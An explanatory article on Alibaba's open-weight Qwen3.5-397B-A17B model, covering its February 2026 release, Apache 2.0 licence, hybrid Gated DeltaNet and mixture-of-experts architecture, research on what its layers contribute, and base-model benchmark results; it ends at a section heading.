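# Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B: the open-weight multimodal model released in February 2026

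## What did Alibaba release on 16 February 2026?

On 16 February 2026, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large language model that takes text, images and video as input and produces text. Its weights are open, so anyone may download the trained model and run it on their own machines. The same day, Alibaba began selling access to a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, through its cloud business.

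Alibaba has since released the much larger Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

### The Qwen team and the launch

Qwen is the name of both a family of models and the Alibaba research group that builds them. The family dates from April 2023, when Alibaba launched a test version under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba was building its AI work around Qwen. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had by then declared artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability, to be the company's "primary objective".

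Alibaba released the model on the eve of the Lunar New Year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba releases Qianwen 3.5, performance comparable to Gemini 3* (2026), and the team closed its GitHub notice with "Happy Chinese New Year!" Several Chinese rivals launched models in the same few weeks. Alibaba also wanted more users for its Qwen chatbot app in a Chinese market that ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek dominated, according to RTHK's *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that one tracker dates the model to 16 February and another to 17 February.

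In its press release, Alibaba (2026) directed developers to Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. The model's files are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and on ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent. Qwen recommends ModelScope to people who cannot reach Hugging Face. The GitHub page has documentation, news and a forum for reporting faults.

### The name and the basic terms

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and together they determine what it produces for a given input. In the name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, "397B" stands for 397 billion total parameters and "A17B" for 17 billion active parameters, the number the model uses to process each token. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word, part of a word or a patch of an image.

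Each token passes through only about 4 per cent of the network, because the model uses a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The selection changes from token to token, so a computer running the model must keep all 397 billion parameters available. The 17 billion active parameters mostly determine how much calculation each token needs, while the total mostly determines how much memory the machine needs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the download at 807 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter, and the sample commands in Qwen's documentation spread the model over eight graphics processors. Willison also pointed to compressed copies from Unsloth, a maker of tools for running models locally, which range from 94.2 to 462 gigabytes. These copies store each parameter with fewer bits, usually at some loss of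 quality.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has a context window of 262,144 tokens, which many sources write as 256K or 262K. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents or images, and the model's own output.

Alibaba presented the model mainly as a basis for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools. The model card, the documentation Qwen published with the weights, includes a small example in which a program gives the model access to the files on a user's desktop and prompts it to tidy them. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Every result takes up room in the context window, which is one reason agents need a large one.

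The files that Alibaba published on 16 February contain the finished model. The base model is an earlier version that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Qwen did publish the base model for a smaller member of the family, Qwen3.5-9B, and recommends those weights for fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) and research, "not direct interaction". The distinction matters when reading test results because Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, *Qwen3.5*, gives separate scores for the finished 397B model and its base version. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the finished model scored 88.4 and the base model 54.6.

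### What the licence permits

Alibaba released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the work, commercially or not, without paying. A company can fine-tune Qwen3.5 on its own documents, sell a product built on the result and keep the modified weights secret. The copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot withdraw these rights from users who keep to the terms, even if it licenses later models differently.

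The conditions apply mainly to people who redistribute the model. They must include a copy of the licence, mark any files they have changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may not use Alibaba's trademarks except to describe where the model came from. The licence also covers any Alibaba patents that the model itself would infringe, but a user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that protection. Alibaba gives no warranty and, as far as the law allows, accepts no liability for damage. Users are responsible for judging whether the model suits their purpose.

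"Open weights" describes the model more exactly than "open source", the term Alibaba and much of the press use. The licence applies to what Alibaba published and does not oblige it to publish anything else. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* lists the training data and methods among the things Alibaba did not disclose. Without them, outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

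### The downloadable model and Qwen3.5-Plus

Sources differ on how Qwen3.5-Plus relates to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Alibaba's press release said the 397B model was "also named 'Qwen3.5-Plus'", and Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) accordingly reported that Alibaba had open-sourced Qwen3.5-Plus. On the model card, however, Qwen describes Plus as the "hosted version corresponding to" the 397B model, with extra features for commercial use. In a post that Willison quoted, Junyang Lin, then the team's technical lead, likewise described Plus as the 397B model behind an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests), with a longer context window, web search and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model has written.

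Lin's account is the most convincing because it matches the model card and comes from someone who built the model. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether the hosted weights match the published ones exactly. Willison had both versions draw a pelican and a bicycle and found the pictures similar in quality, which fits Lin's description but is very weak evidence.

Alibaba also sells access to the open model under the model's own name through the same cloud service, so users can access it in three ways. The table draws on the model card and two Alibaba Cloud documentation pages, *qwen3.5-397b-a17b* and *qwen3.5-plus*.

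| | Downloaded weights | Open model through Alibaba's API | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | 262,144 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Web search | The user adds it | Available in most regions | Available in most regions |
| Fine-tuning | The licence allows it | Not available | Not available |

The two versions differ less than the launch material suggests. Alibaba's service includes web search with both hosted models. People who run the weights themselves can extend the context window past a million tokens with YaRN, a technique that rescales how the model encodes each token's position. Qwen warns that common open-source software applies this rescaling to every input, which may harm results on shorter texts, and advises turning YaRN on only for long ones. Plus offers the million-token window by default.

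Alibaba later added a version of Qwen3.5-Plus dated 20 April 2026, which Alibaba Cloud describes as faster and substantially better at coding as an agent than the February version. Qwen's GitHub page lists no matching update to the 397B weights. A test result for "Qwen3.5-Plus" is therefore evidence about the downloadable model only if it comes from the February version.

### Auto, thinking and fast modes

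Visitors to Qwen Chat, Alibaba's website for trying its models, can choose among three modes. In "thinking" mode, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer, which helps with hard problems but takes more time and tokens. In "fast" mode, it answers at once. In "auto" mode, it adapts the amount of reasoning to the question and can use web search and the code interpreter.

People who run the weights themselves get thinking by default and can turn it off with a setting. In the previous generation, Qwen3, some models let users switch by typing "/think" or "/nothink" into the conversation, which Qwen3.5 does not officially support. Others came as two separate models, one that reasoned first and one that did not. In *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis called the return to a single model a reversal.

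### The models that came before

Alibaba measures Qwen3.5 mostly against four of its own earlier models:

- Qwen3-235B-A22B, the direct predecessor, is an open-weight text model from 2025 with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters.
- Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has more than a trillion parameters, and Alibaba sells access to it without releasing the weights.
- Qwen3-VL is the open-weight line for images and video, also from September 2025.
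- Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released on 11 September 2025 with 80 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, was the trial run for the architecture that Qwen3.5 uses.

Until February 2026, a developer who wanted Alibaba's best open model for text and its best open model for images had to run two different networks. Qwen3.5 merged the two model lines. Artificial Analysis saw this as part of a wider industry move towards models that handle text and images from the start. The merger suits one of the uses Alibaba advertised, turning a hand-drawn sketch of a screen layout into working code, because the model has to both read a picture and write a program.

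### The smaller Qwen3.5 models

Alibaba promised more sizes at the launch, and seven smaller open-weight models followed within two weeks. Qwen gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion |
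| 24 February | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | all |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | all |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | all |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | all |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | all |

The models without an "A" in their names are dense, meaning every token passes through the whole network. In Alibaba's tests, the dense 27B model generally did better than the 35B-A3B model, which has more parameters in total but uses only 3 billion per token. All eight models accept text, images and video, and all carry the Apache 2.0 licence. The 9B model is small enough to run on a consumer laptop, while the 397B model is far too large.

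Alibaba also offered Qwen3.5-Flash, a cheaper hosted model that corresponds to the 35B-A3B weights as Plus does to the 397B. On launch day, Caixin reported plans for a stronger flagship, Qwen3.5-Max. The name "Qwen3.5" alone can refer to anything from a model that fits on a phone to one that needs a whole server, but in news reports from launch week it nearly always refers to the 397B model.

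## How does the model's architecture work?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 60 layers, and every token passes through all of them. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, then uses a mixture of experts to process each token separately. In 15 layers, the mixing step uses full attention, which draws directly on every earlier token and takes more computation as the text gets longer. The other 45 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size memory and corrects it with each new token.

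Alibaba took this design from Qwen3-Next, its trial model of September 2025. Alibaba Cloud says that a sparser mixture of experts, multi-token prediction and some unspecified "stability optimizations" also came from that model. Alibaba has not published a technical report on Qwen3.5, as SemiAnalysis points out, but the model card and configuration file give the dimensions of the main parts. Those dimensions are enough to calculate how much memory a long text needs and how many of the 397 billion parameters each part holds.

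### One token's path through the layers

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A text token starts as 4,096 numbers from a table with one row for each of the 248,320 entries in the vocabulary. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns patches of images and video into vectors, which join the text vectors in a single sequence.

The vector then passes through 15 blocks with the same layout, which Qwen writes as 15 × (3 × (Gated DeltaNet → MoE) → 1 × (Gated Attention → MoE)). Each block has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, and all four end with a mixture of experts. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can still reach a late one. After the sixtieth layer, the model scores every vocabulary entry as a possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually with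 some randomness, and the process starts again with that token added to the text.

### Full attention and the KV cache

In a full-attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content filed under that label. For each new token, the layer scores its query against the key of every token so far by taking their dot product (multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results). A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. If a contract defines a term on page 2 and uses it on page 300, a token on page 300 can draw almost entirely on the definition.

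This precision takes a lot of computation. The hundred-thousandth token needs a hundred thousand comparisons, and the total work grows with the square of the text's length. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them. The cache grows with every token, and the hardware has to read all of it to produce the next token.

Each attention layer runs 32 of these searches in parallel, in units called heads, and each head uses a query of 256 numbers. The 32 heads share two sets of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the cache would be 16 times as large.

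Dot products alone carry no information about word order. The model adds it with rotary position embeddings, which rotate 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a later model with the same mix of layers, reports that leaving these embeddings out made little difference during pretraining. After the later stages of training, however, the version without them was much more likely to generate text without ever stopping.

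### Linear attention and the gated delta rule

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a single matrix, S. In the plain form, the model adds each new token to the matrix and reads the matrix with the token's query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The matrix stays the same size however long the text is. But every token adds something and nothing removes anything, so old contents pile up under the new. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, trace two repairs to this scheme. One lets the whole memory fade over time, and the other erases what the memory holds under a key before writing a new value there. Gated DeltaNet combines them in the gated delta rule, given here in the notation of Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*:

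Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the token's position in the text.
- Sₜ is the memory after token t. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it has 128 rows and 128 columns in each head.
- qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the token's query, key and value, each a column of 128 numbers.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix, so vₜkₜᵀ has the same shape as the memory.
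- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.
- αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives.
- βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old one.
- oₜ is the output for token t.

The rule works as a correction. The model first multiplies the old memory by αₜ. It then reads out what the memory holds under the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes the difference (the "delta") back, scaled by βₜ.

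For example, suppose the memory starts empty and receives the value v₁ = (3, 1) under the key k = (1, 0), which has length 1. It then receives the value v₂ = (1, 4) under the same key.

With plain linear attention, the memory becomes v₁kᵀ + v₂kᵀ. Reading it with the query k gives v₁ + v₂ = (4, 5), which is neither value.

With the gated delta rule and α = β = 1, the memory after the first step is v₁kᵀ. The second step gives v₁kᵀ(I − kkᵀ) + v₂kᵀ. Because k has length 1, kᵀk equals 1, so the first term becomes v₁kᵀ − v₁kᵀ = 0. This leaves v₂kᵀ, so querying with k returns (1, 4), the newer value.

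With β = 0.5 at the second step, the query returns (2, 2.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. With α fixed at 0.99, a value that no later token overwrites still fades to about 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens.

In the real model, each head calculates its own α and β for each token from that token's vector, using weights learned in training. A short convolution blends each token's query, key and value with those of the three tokens before it, which gives the layer some local context before it writes to memory. The layer then scales every query and key to length 1, as in the example.

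Hatamizadeh and colleagues criticize the rule for using β to control both how much the model erases and how much it writes, since the best amounts may differ. Their design controls the two separately. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, it had the best overall results of the designs they compared, including Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba's model uses the older rule, with a single β.

### Memory for a full context window

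DeltaNet's fixed-size memory saves space on long texts. By the dimensions on the model card, one full-attention layer stores two keys and two values of 256 numbers each for every token. That makes 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number. A DeltaNet layer has 64 heads with a 128 × 128 memory each, or 1,048,576 numbers in total. At the same precision, it needs about 2.1 megabytes whether the text has ten tokens or a quarter of a million.

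| | Size of the memory | At 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model's 15 full-attention layers | 30,720 bytes per token | 8.1 GB |
| 60 full-attention layers, for comparison | 122,880 bytes per token | 32.2 GB |
| The model's 45 DeltaNet layers | 94 million bytes in total | 0.1 GB |

On long texts, the hybrid design cuts the memory needed to store context to about a quarter of what 60 attention layers would use. Up to 3,072 tokens, the DeltaNet memories take more room than the KV cache of the 15 attention layers. At 1,010,000 tokens, the longest text the downloadable model supports, the cache takes about 31 gigabytes, compared with 124 gigabytes for 60 attention layers.

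These figures are for one conversation, and a server needs a separate cache for each user. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5's speed advantage over Qwen3-Max grows as texts get longer, which is consistent with these figures.

However, the same dimensions give a DeltaNet layer more parameters outside its experts than a full-attention layer, about 118 million compared with about 105 million.

### Output gates

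Both kinds of layer have an output gate, which scales each number in the layer's result before the layer adds the result to the token's vector. In gated attention, the model calculates a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each number, based on the current token. The closer the multiplier is to 0, the less that number contributes to the token's vector.

Full attention benefits from a gate because softmax weights always add up to 1, so an attention head must distribute its full weight even when no earlier token is relevant. In many models, the surplus weight goes to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. A gate lets the model shut off the head's output instead. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book with a part on Qwen3.5, Verma (2026) presents gated attention as a fix for attention sinks.

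The original Gated DeltaNet used the SiLU gate function, which has no upper limit. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes, the Qwen team switched to a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1. The team reports consistent improvements from the change but gives no separate figures for it.

### Routing and the parameter count

After the mixing step, each token goes to the layer's mixture of experts, which has 512 routed experts and one shared expert. A small matrix called the router scores each routed expert for the current token. The ten with the highest scores process the token, along with the shared expert, which processes every token. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to routed experts with higher scores. Each layer makes its own selection of ten experts.

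"Expert" is a loose name, because the division of work between experts comes from training and nobody assigns them subjects. Each expert is a small network with three matrices of 4,096 × 1,024 numbers. Two of them each shrink the token's vector to 1,024 numbers, and the expert multiplies the two results together. The third expands the product back to 4,096 numbers.

Three such matrices have 12.6 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 60 layers, the routed experts come to about 387 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. Eleven experts work on a token in each layer, which makes about 8.3 billion active parameters. The model card's dimensions also show where the rest of the 17 billion lies:

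| Part of the model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 386.5 | 7.5 |
| Shared experts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 45 layers | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Full attention, 15 layers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 396.3 | 17.3 |

The sums come close to Alibaba's figures of 397 billion and 17 billion. The vision encoder probably accounts for most of the small gap in the total. The active count depends slightly on whether the input table is included, because the model reads only one row of it for each token. Without that table, the sum is 16.3 billion.

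The experts hold about 98 per cent of the model's parameters but less than half of those used for any one token. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the total parameter count but barely change the number used per token.

### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally runs through all its layers once for every token it produces. The hardware spends much of that time fetching parameters and cached data from memory, which leaves its calculating units partly idle. Multi-token prediction uses this idle capacity. Alibaba trained an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. The software keeps the predictions before the first wrong one and replaces that one with the main model's choice.

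Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the module predicts "Paris", a full stop and "It". If the main model would continue with "Paris", a full stop and "The", the software accepts the first two predictions and corrects the third, so one pass of the main model produces three tokens. With a correct checking procedure, the module affects only the speed, because the main model determines every final token.

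Qwen recommends guessing two or three tokens at a time, depending on the serving software. The launch material gives no figure for how many guesses are right. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports an average of 4.06 tokens per pass with four guesses, which must include the main model's own token. The average was 4.29 on mathematics problems and 3.44 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, where the next words are harder to guess.

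The module may also explain why the download is larger than the official parameter count implies. At two bytes per parameter, the 807-gigabyte download would hold about 403 billion parameters, some 6.5 billion more than the official total. One additional layer with its own 512 experts would have about that many parameters.

### Why one attention layer in four?

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes using full attention in one of every four layers as a good balance between efficiency and quality, and as particularly important for long texts. The paper compares this design with others to support the choice, but it does not compare different ratios of full-attention layers to other layers.

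Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared ratios of linear to full-attention layers in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of linear attention. The hybrids had 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear layers for each full-attention layer. General language scores barely changed with the ratio. The team measured recall with RULER, a set of tests on finding and combining facts in a text, and it nearly doubled between 24:1 and 3:1. At 3:1, most designs came close to or exceeded the recall of a model with full attention throughout, and Gated DeltaNet had its best recall at that ratio. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer.

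This is good evidence that a model needs a fair amount of full attention, but weaker evidence that a quarter is the right share. Wang and colleagues did not train any hybrid with a larger share, so they could not see whether recall would have kept rising. Their models were also far smaller than Alibaba's and had a context window of 4,096 tokens, a sixty-fourth of the 397B model's.

The Qwen team compared three versions of a larger, 28-layer model based on the Qwen3.5 architecture, with 25 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. It trained each version on 400 billion tokens of short texts, then on 80 billion tokens of texts up to 32,000 tokens long. One version used full attention in every layer. The two hybrids used full attention only in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one hybrid used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention limited to the previous 128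 tokens.

| Version | Average score on nine tests | MATH | EvalPlus (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention throughout | 49.87 | 49.40 | 51.01 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 51.15 | 45.48 | 52.12 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 53.81 | 53.98 | 49.71 |

The DeltaNet hybrid, which uses less compute than full attention, scored higher on eight of the nine tests, all except EvalPlus. The Qwen team cautions that the comparison cannot show which component caused each improvement. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, languages and code, but not recall over long texts, where a fixed-size memory is most likely to perform poorly.

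### What each kind of layer contributes

Researchers have studied what each type of layer contributes by removing parts of smaller Qwen3.5 models, which share the three-to-one layout. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 7.6 for the intact model, 625 without the attention layers and 268,337 without the DeltaNet layers. The last figure is no better than guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries. Removing either type of layer reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35 per cent to zero.

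The gap in perplexity is weak evidence that DeltaNet is far more important than attention, because the experiment removed three times as many DeltaNet layers as attention layers. It also skipped whole layers, including the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Removing 18 layers at random raised perplexity even more, to an average of about 1.7 million.

The clearest finding is how much the model depends on its first layer, which is a DeltaNet layer. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 across five trials, but nearly all of that came from the one trial that removed the first layer. The other four trials averaged 350. Removing the six attention layers did less harm than the five-trial average but somewhat more than the average of the other four.

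Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, used a finer method. They switched off only the DeltaNet mixing step and left the rest of each layer in place. They mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers. The model read eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and had to give the value for one key. It normally got every answer right, but its accuracy fell to 1% when the mixing step was off in the first three DeltaNet layers, even though all the attention layers still worked.

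Zeng and colleagues then replaced those first layers with a simple fixed calculation applied to each token separately, and accuracy returned to 1.00. For this task, the early layers put each token into a form that the later layers can use, and they do not need to store information from earlier tokens.

A block of DeltaNet layers in the middle of the network, layers 16 to 18, supplies the query that the next full-attention layer uses to search a dictionary in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary and different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token from the first run into the second. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the question from the first prompt. Copying the output of any other DeltaNet block had no effect.

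The model has some redundancy. When Zeng and colleagues switched off this middle block, the next attention layer no longer found the right entry, but later attention layers corrected this and accuracy stayed at 1.00. In the 0.8B model, the same operation cut accuracy to 0.13. Across six Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones spread the work over a chain of blocks, so the 397B model probably does too.

### Where a fixed-size memory loses recall

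A DeltaNet head can store two values without interference only if their keys are perpendicular (their dot product is zero). Each key has 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can all be perpendicular to one another. A long text has far more facts than that, so keys overlap and their values interfere.

Suppose two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6. The model writes v₁ under the first key and then v₂ under the second, with α = β = 1. A query with the second key returns v₂ exactly. A query with the first returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, so v₂ has almost as much weight as the correct value, v₁. The delta rule keeps values from accumulating under a single key, but it cannot keep a write from altering what is stored under similar keys.

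Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each kind of memory carries in practice. They had a model read a passage, deleted either its KV cache or its DeltaNet memory, and then asked a question. They also checked that the restored memory really affected the output, because much public software silently ignores it. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-4B:

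| Task | Both memories | DeltaNet memory only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the value for a dictionary key | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Keep up a persona described earlier | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Exact recall depended entirely on the KV cache, while the language and style of the answer depended mostly on the DeltaNet memory. With only the KV cache, a model could often name the language it was supposed to use but still replied in English. The pattern also held in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, though the 27B model maintained the persona from the KV cache alone in 31 per cent of cases.

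Deleting a memory leaves the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of the failures. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one passage with the DeltaNet memory from another. In the 4B and 9B models, the facts in every answer came from the passage that supplied the KV cache, and the language came from the passage that supplied the DeltaNet memory.

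The errors show that the fixed-size memory kept the theme of a list but lost the exact words. Afendulev and colleagues gave the 4B model lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow", and asked whether "sleep" had been among them. With only the DeltaNet memory, the model wrongly answered yes to 87 per cent of such questions, compared with 10 per cent for unrelated words.

A plausible explanation for the zeros in the table is that hybrid models come to rely on full attention for exact recall during training, because it is better at this than linear attention. Limited memory in the linear-attention layers cannot explain the zeros, because the model also failed with very short lists. Models that use only linear attention also manage some exact recall. If the 397B model works the same way as the hybrid models tested, finding a particular clause in a long contract depends on its 15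 full-attention layers.

The full-attention layers can be enough for recalling details from a long text. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had the same three-to-one mix of layers as Qwen3.5 before the Qwen team replaced its full attention with a cheaper variety. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that, before the change, the model scored 94.2 at 256,000 tokens on a version of MRCR that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. Its score fell to 30.7 at 512,000 tokens and 20.7 at a million. The team had trained it on 256,000-token texts, so the fixed-size memory may not be the cause of the drop at longer lengths. The 397B model differs in other respects, but these scores are a reason to doubt its recall when users extend its context window to a million tokens.

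### Why such models are harder to train

The fixed-size memory makes training harder to run in parallel. A full-attention layer can process all the tokens of a text at once during training, but a DeltaNet layer needs the memory from one token before it can update it for the next, and graphics processors are slow at long chains of small steps. Developers therefore split the text into chunks. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show how to reduce the updates within a chunk to large matrix multiplications, which the hardware does well, so that only the chunks have to run in sequence. This method requires specialised code, and the Qwen team wrote its own, called FlashQLA. It runs two to three times as fast as a widely used open-source version in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass, the stage of training used to calculate how to change the parameters.

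Choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, is another difficulty. Developers like to find a good rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Liu and Gu trained Gated DeltaNet models of several widths and found that the best rate changed with width under the standard set-up. Researchers had already worked out scaling rules for the same problem in ordinary transformers, but those rules do not fit Gated DeltaNet, partly because the weights behind α and β need different treatment. Liu and Gu derived new rules that let developers reuse the same rate across widths. Alibaba's Qwen team instead fits formulas for the learning rate to results from smaller models.

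Some evidence also suggests that the Qwen3.5 design can be unstable in training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that in stress tests at four times the best learning rate, a model with the older structure often had loss spikes, or sudden jumps in its prediction error, while the newer recipe remained stable. Both have the same mix of DeltaNet and full attention, so the hybrid layout alone cannot explain the difference. The newer recipe changed how layers add their results to the token's vector and used a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. The tests were deliberately extreme and do not show that the 397B model's training was unstable.

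The mixture of experts causes problems in reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns for its attempts at tasks. Some RL methods compare the probability of each token before and after an update. A small change to the model can send a token to different experts and sharply change that probability. Verma writes that these comparisons can cause training to collapse, and that a method called GSPO prevents this by comparing the probabilities of whole answers instead. Verma also found that quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits, changed the choice of experts while a model was generating its attempts. As a result, the model was trained on answers that had effectively come from a slightly different model.

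## How was it trained, and what has Alibaba not disclosed?

Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, images and video. Alibaba then refined the resulting base model into the finished one in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning (RL). Almost everything known about either stage comes from a few paragraphs of the launch announcement, which give several relative figures, such as speed-ups, but hardly any absolute ones.

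### Pretraining data

Alibaba Cloud says it trained the model on far more "visual-text tokens" than Qwen3, with stricter filtering and more Chinese, English, multilingual, scientific and reasoning material. The comparison is hard to interpret because Qwen3 was a text model. Alibaba may mean text and visual tokens added together, since it trained Qwen3.5 on both from the start.

The announcement has no token count. The nearest thing to one is a remark that the training system scaled "stably to tens of trillions of tokens", which could mean 20 trillion or 90 trillion. This matters for estimating how much computation Alibaba used. A common rule of thumb is

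C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how the parameters should change. With N = 17 billion, 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and 90 trillion about 9.2 × 10²⁴. The rule leaves out the vision encoder, the extra cost of attention on long texts, and all of the RL.

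### Base-model results

Alibaba compared its base model with four others: its own Qwen3-235B, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Qwen3.5 came first on 17 of the 18 tests and tied for first on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 42.84 | 44.56 | 43.46 | 44.86 | 57.96 |
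| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 67.73 | 65.00 | 62.82 | 67.64 | 76.01 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 87.33 | 86.56 | 88.11 | 87.38 | 88.61 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 71.84 | 61.84 | 64.40 | 71.50 | 74.14 |
| MultiPL-E (code in several languages) | 65.94 | 62.51 | 61.88 | 70.64 | 79.39 |
| SWE-agentless (repairing real software) | 31.77 | 29.23 | 34.67 | 28.54 | 43.26 |
| KoRBench (reasoning from unfamiliar rules) | 50.80 | 52.80 | 54.00 | 53.84 | 54.08 |

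Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, the fewest of the five models. The others have 22 to 37 billion. Qwen3.5 leads by 13 points on SuperGPQA and by more than 8 on MMLU-Pro and both coding tests in the table. It leads by half a point or less on MMLU and KoRBench. All five models score above 86 on MMLU, so there is little room to improve.

The lead on SuperGPQA could come from more scientific data or from training material that closely resembled the test, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell which without seeing the data. Alibaba also doesn't give the prompts or settings for these tests. The lead over Kimi mostly disappears in the finished models, where Qwen3.5 scored 70.4 on SuperGPQA and the newer Kimi K2.5 scored 69.2.

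Alibaba's boldest claim about pretraining is that the new base model matches the much larger Qwen3-Max base model. The results table has no column for Qwen3-Max, so it gives no scores for the comparison.

### Dividing the model among processors

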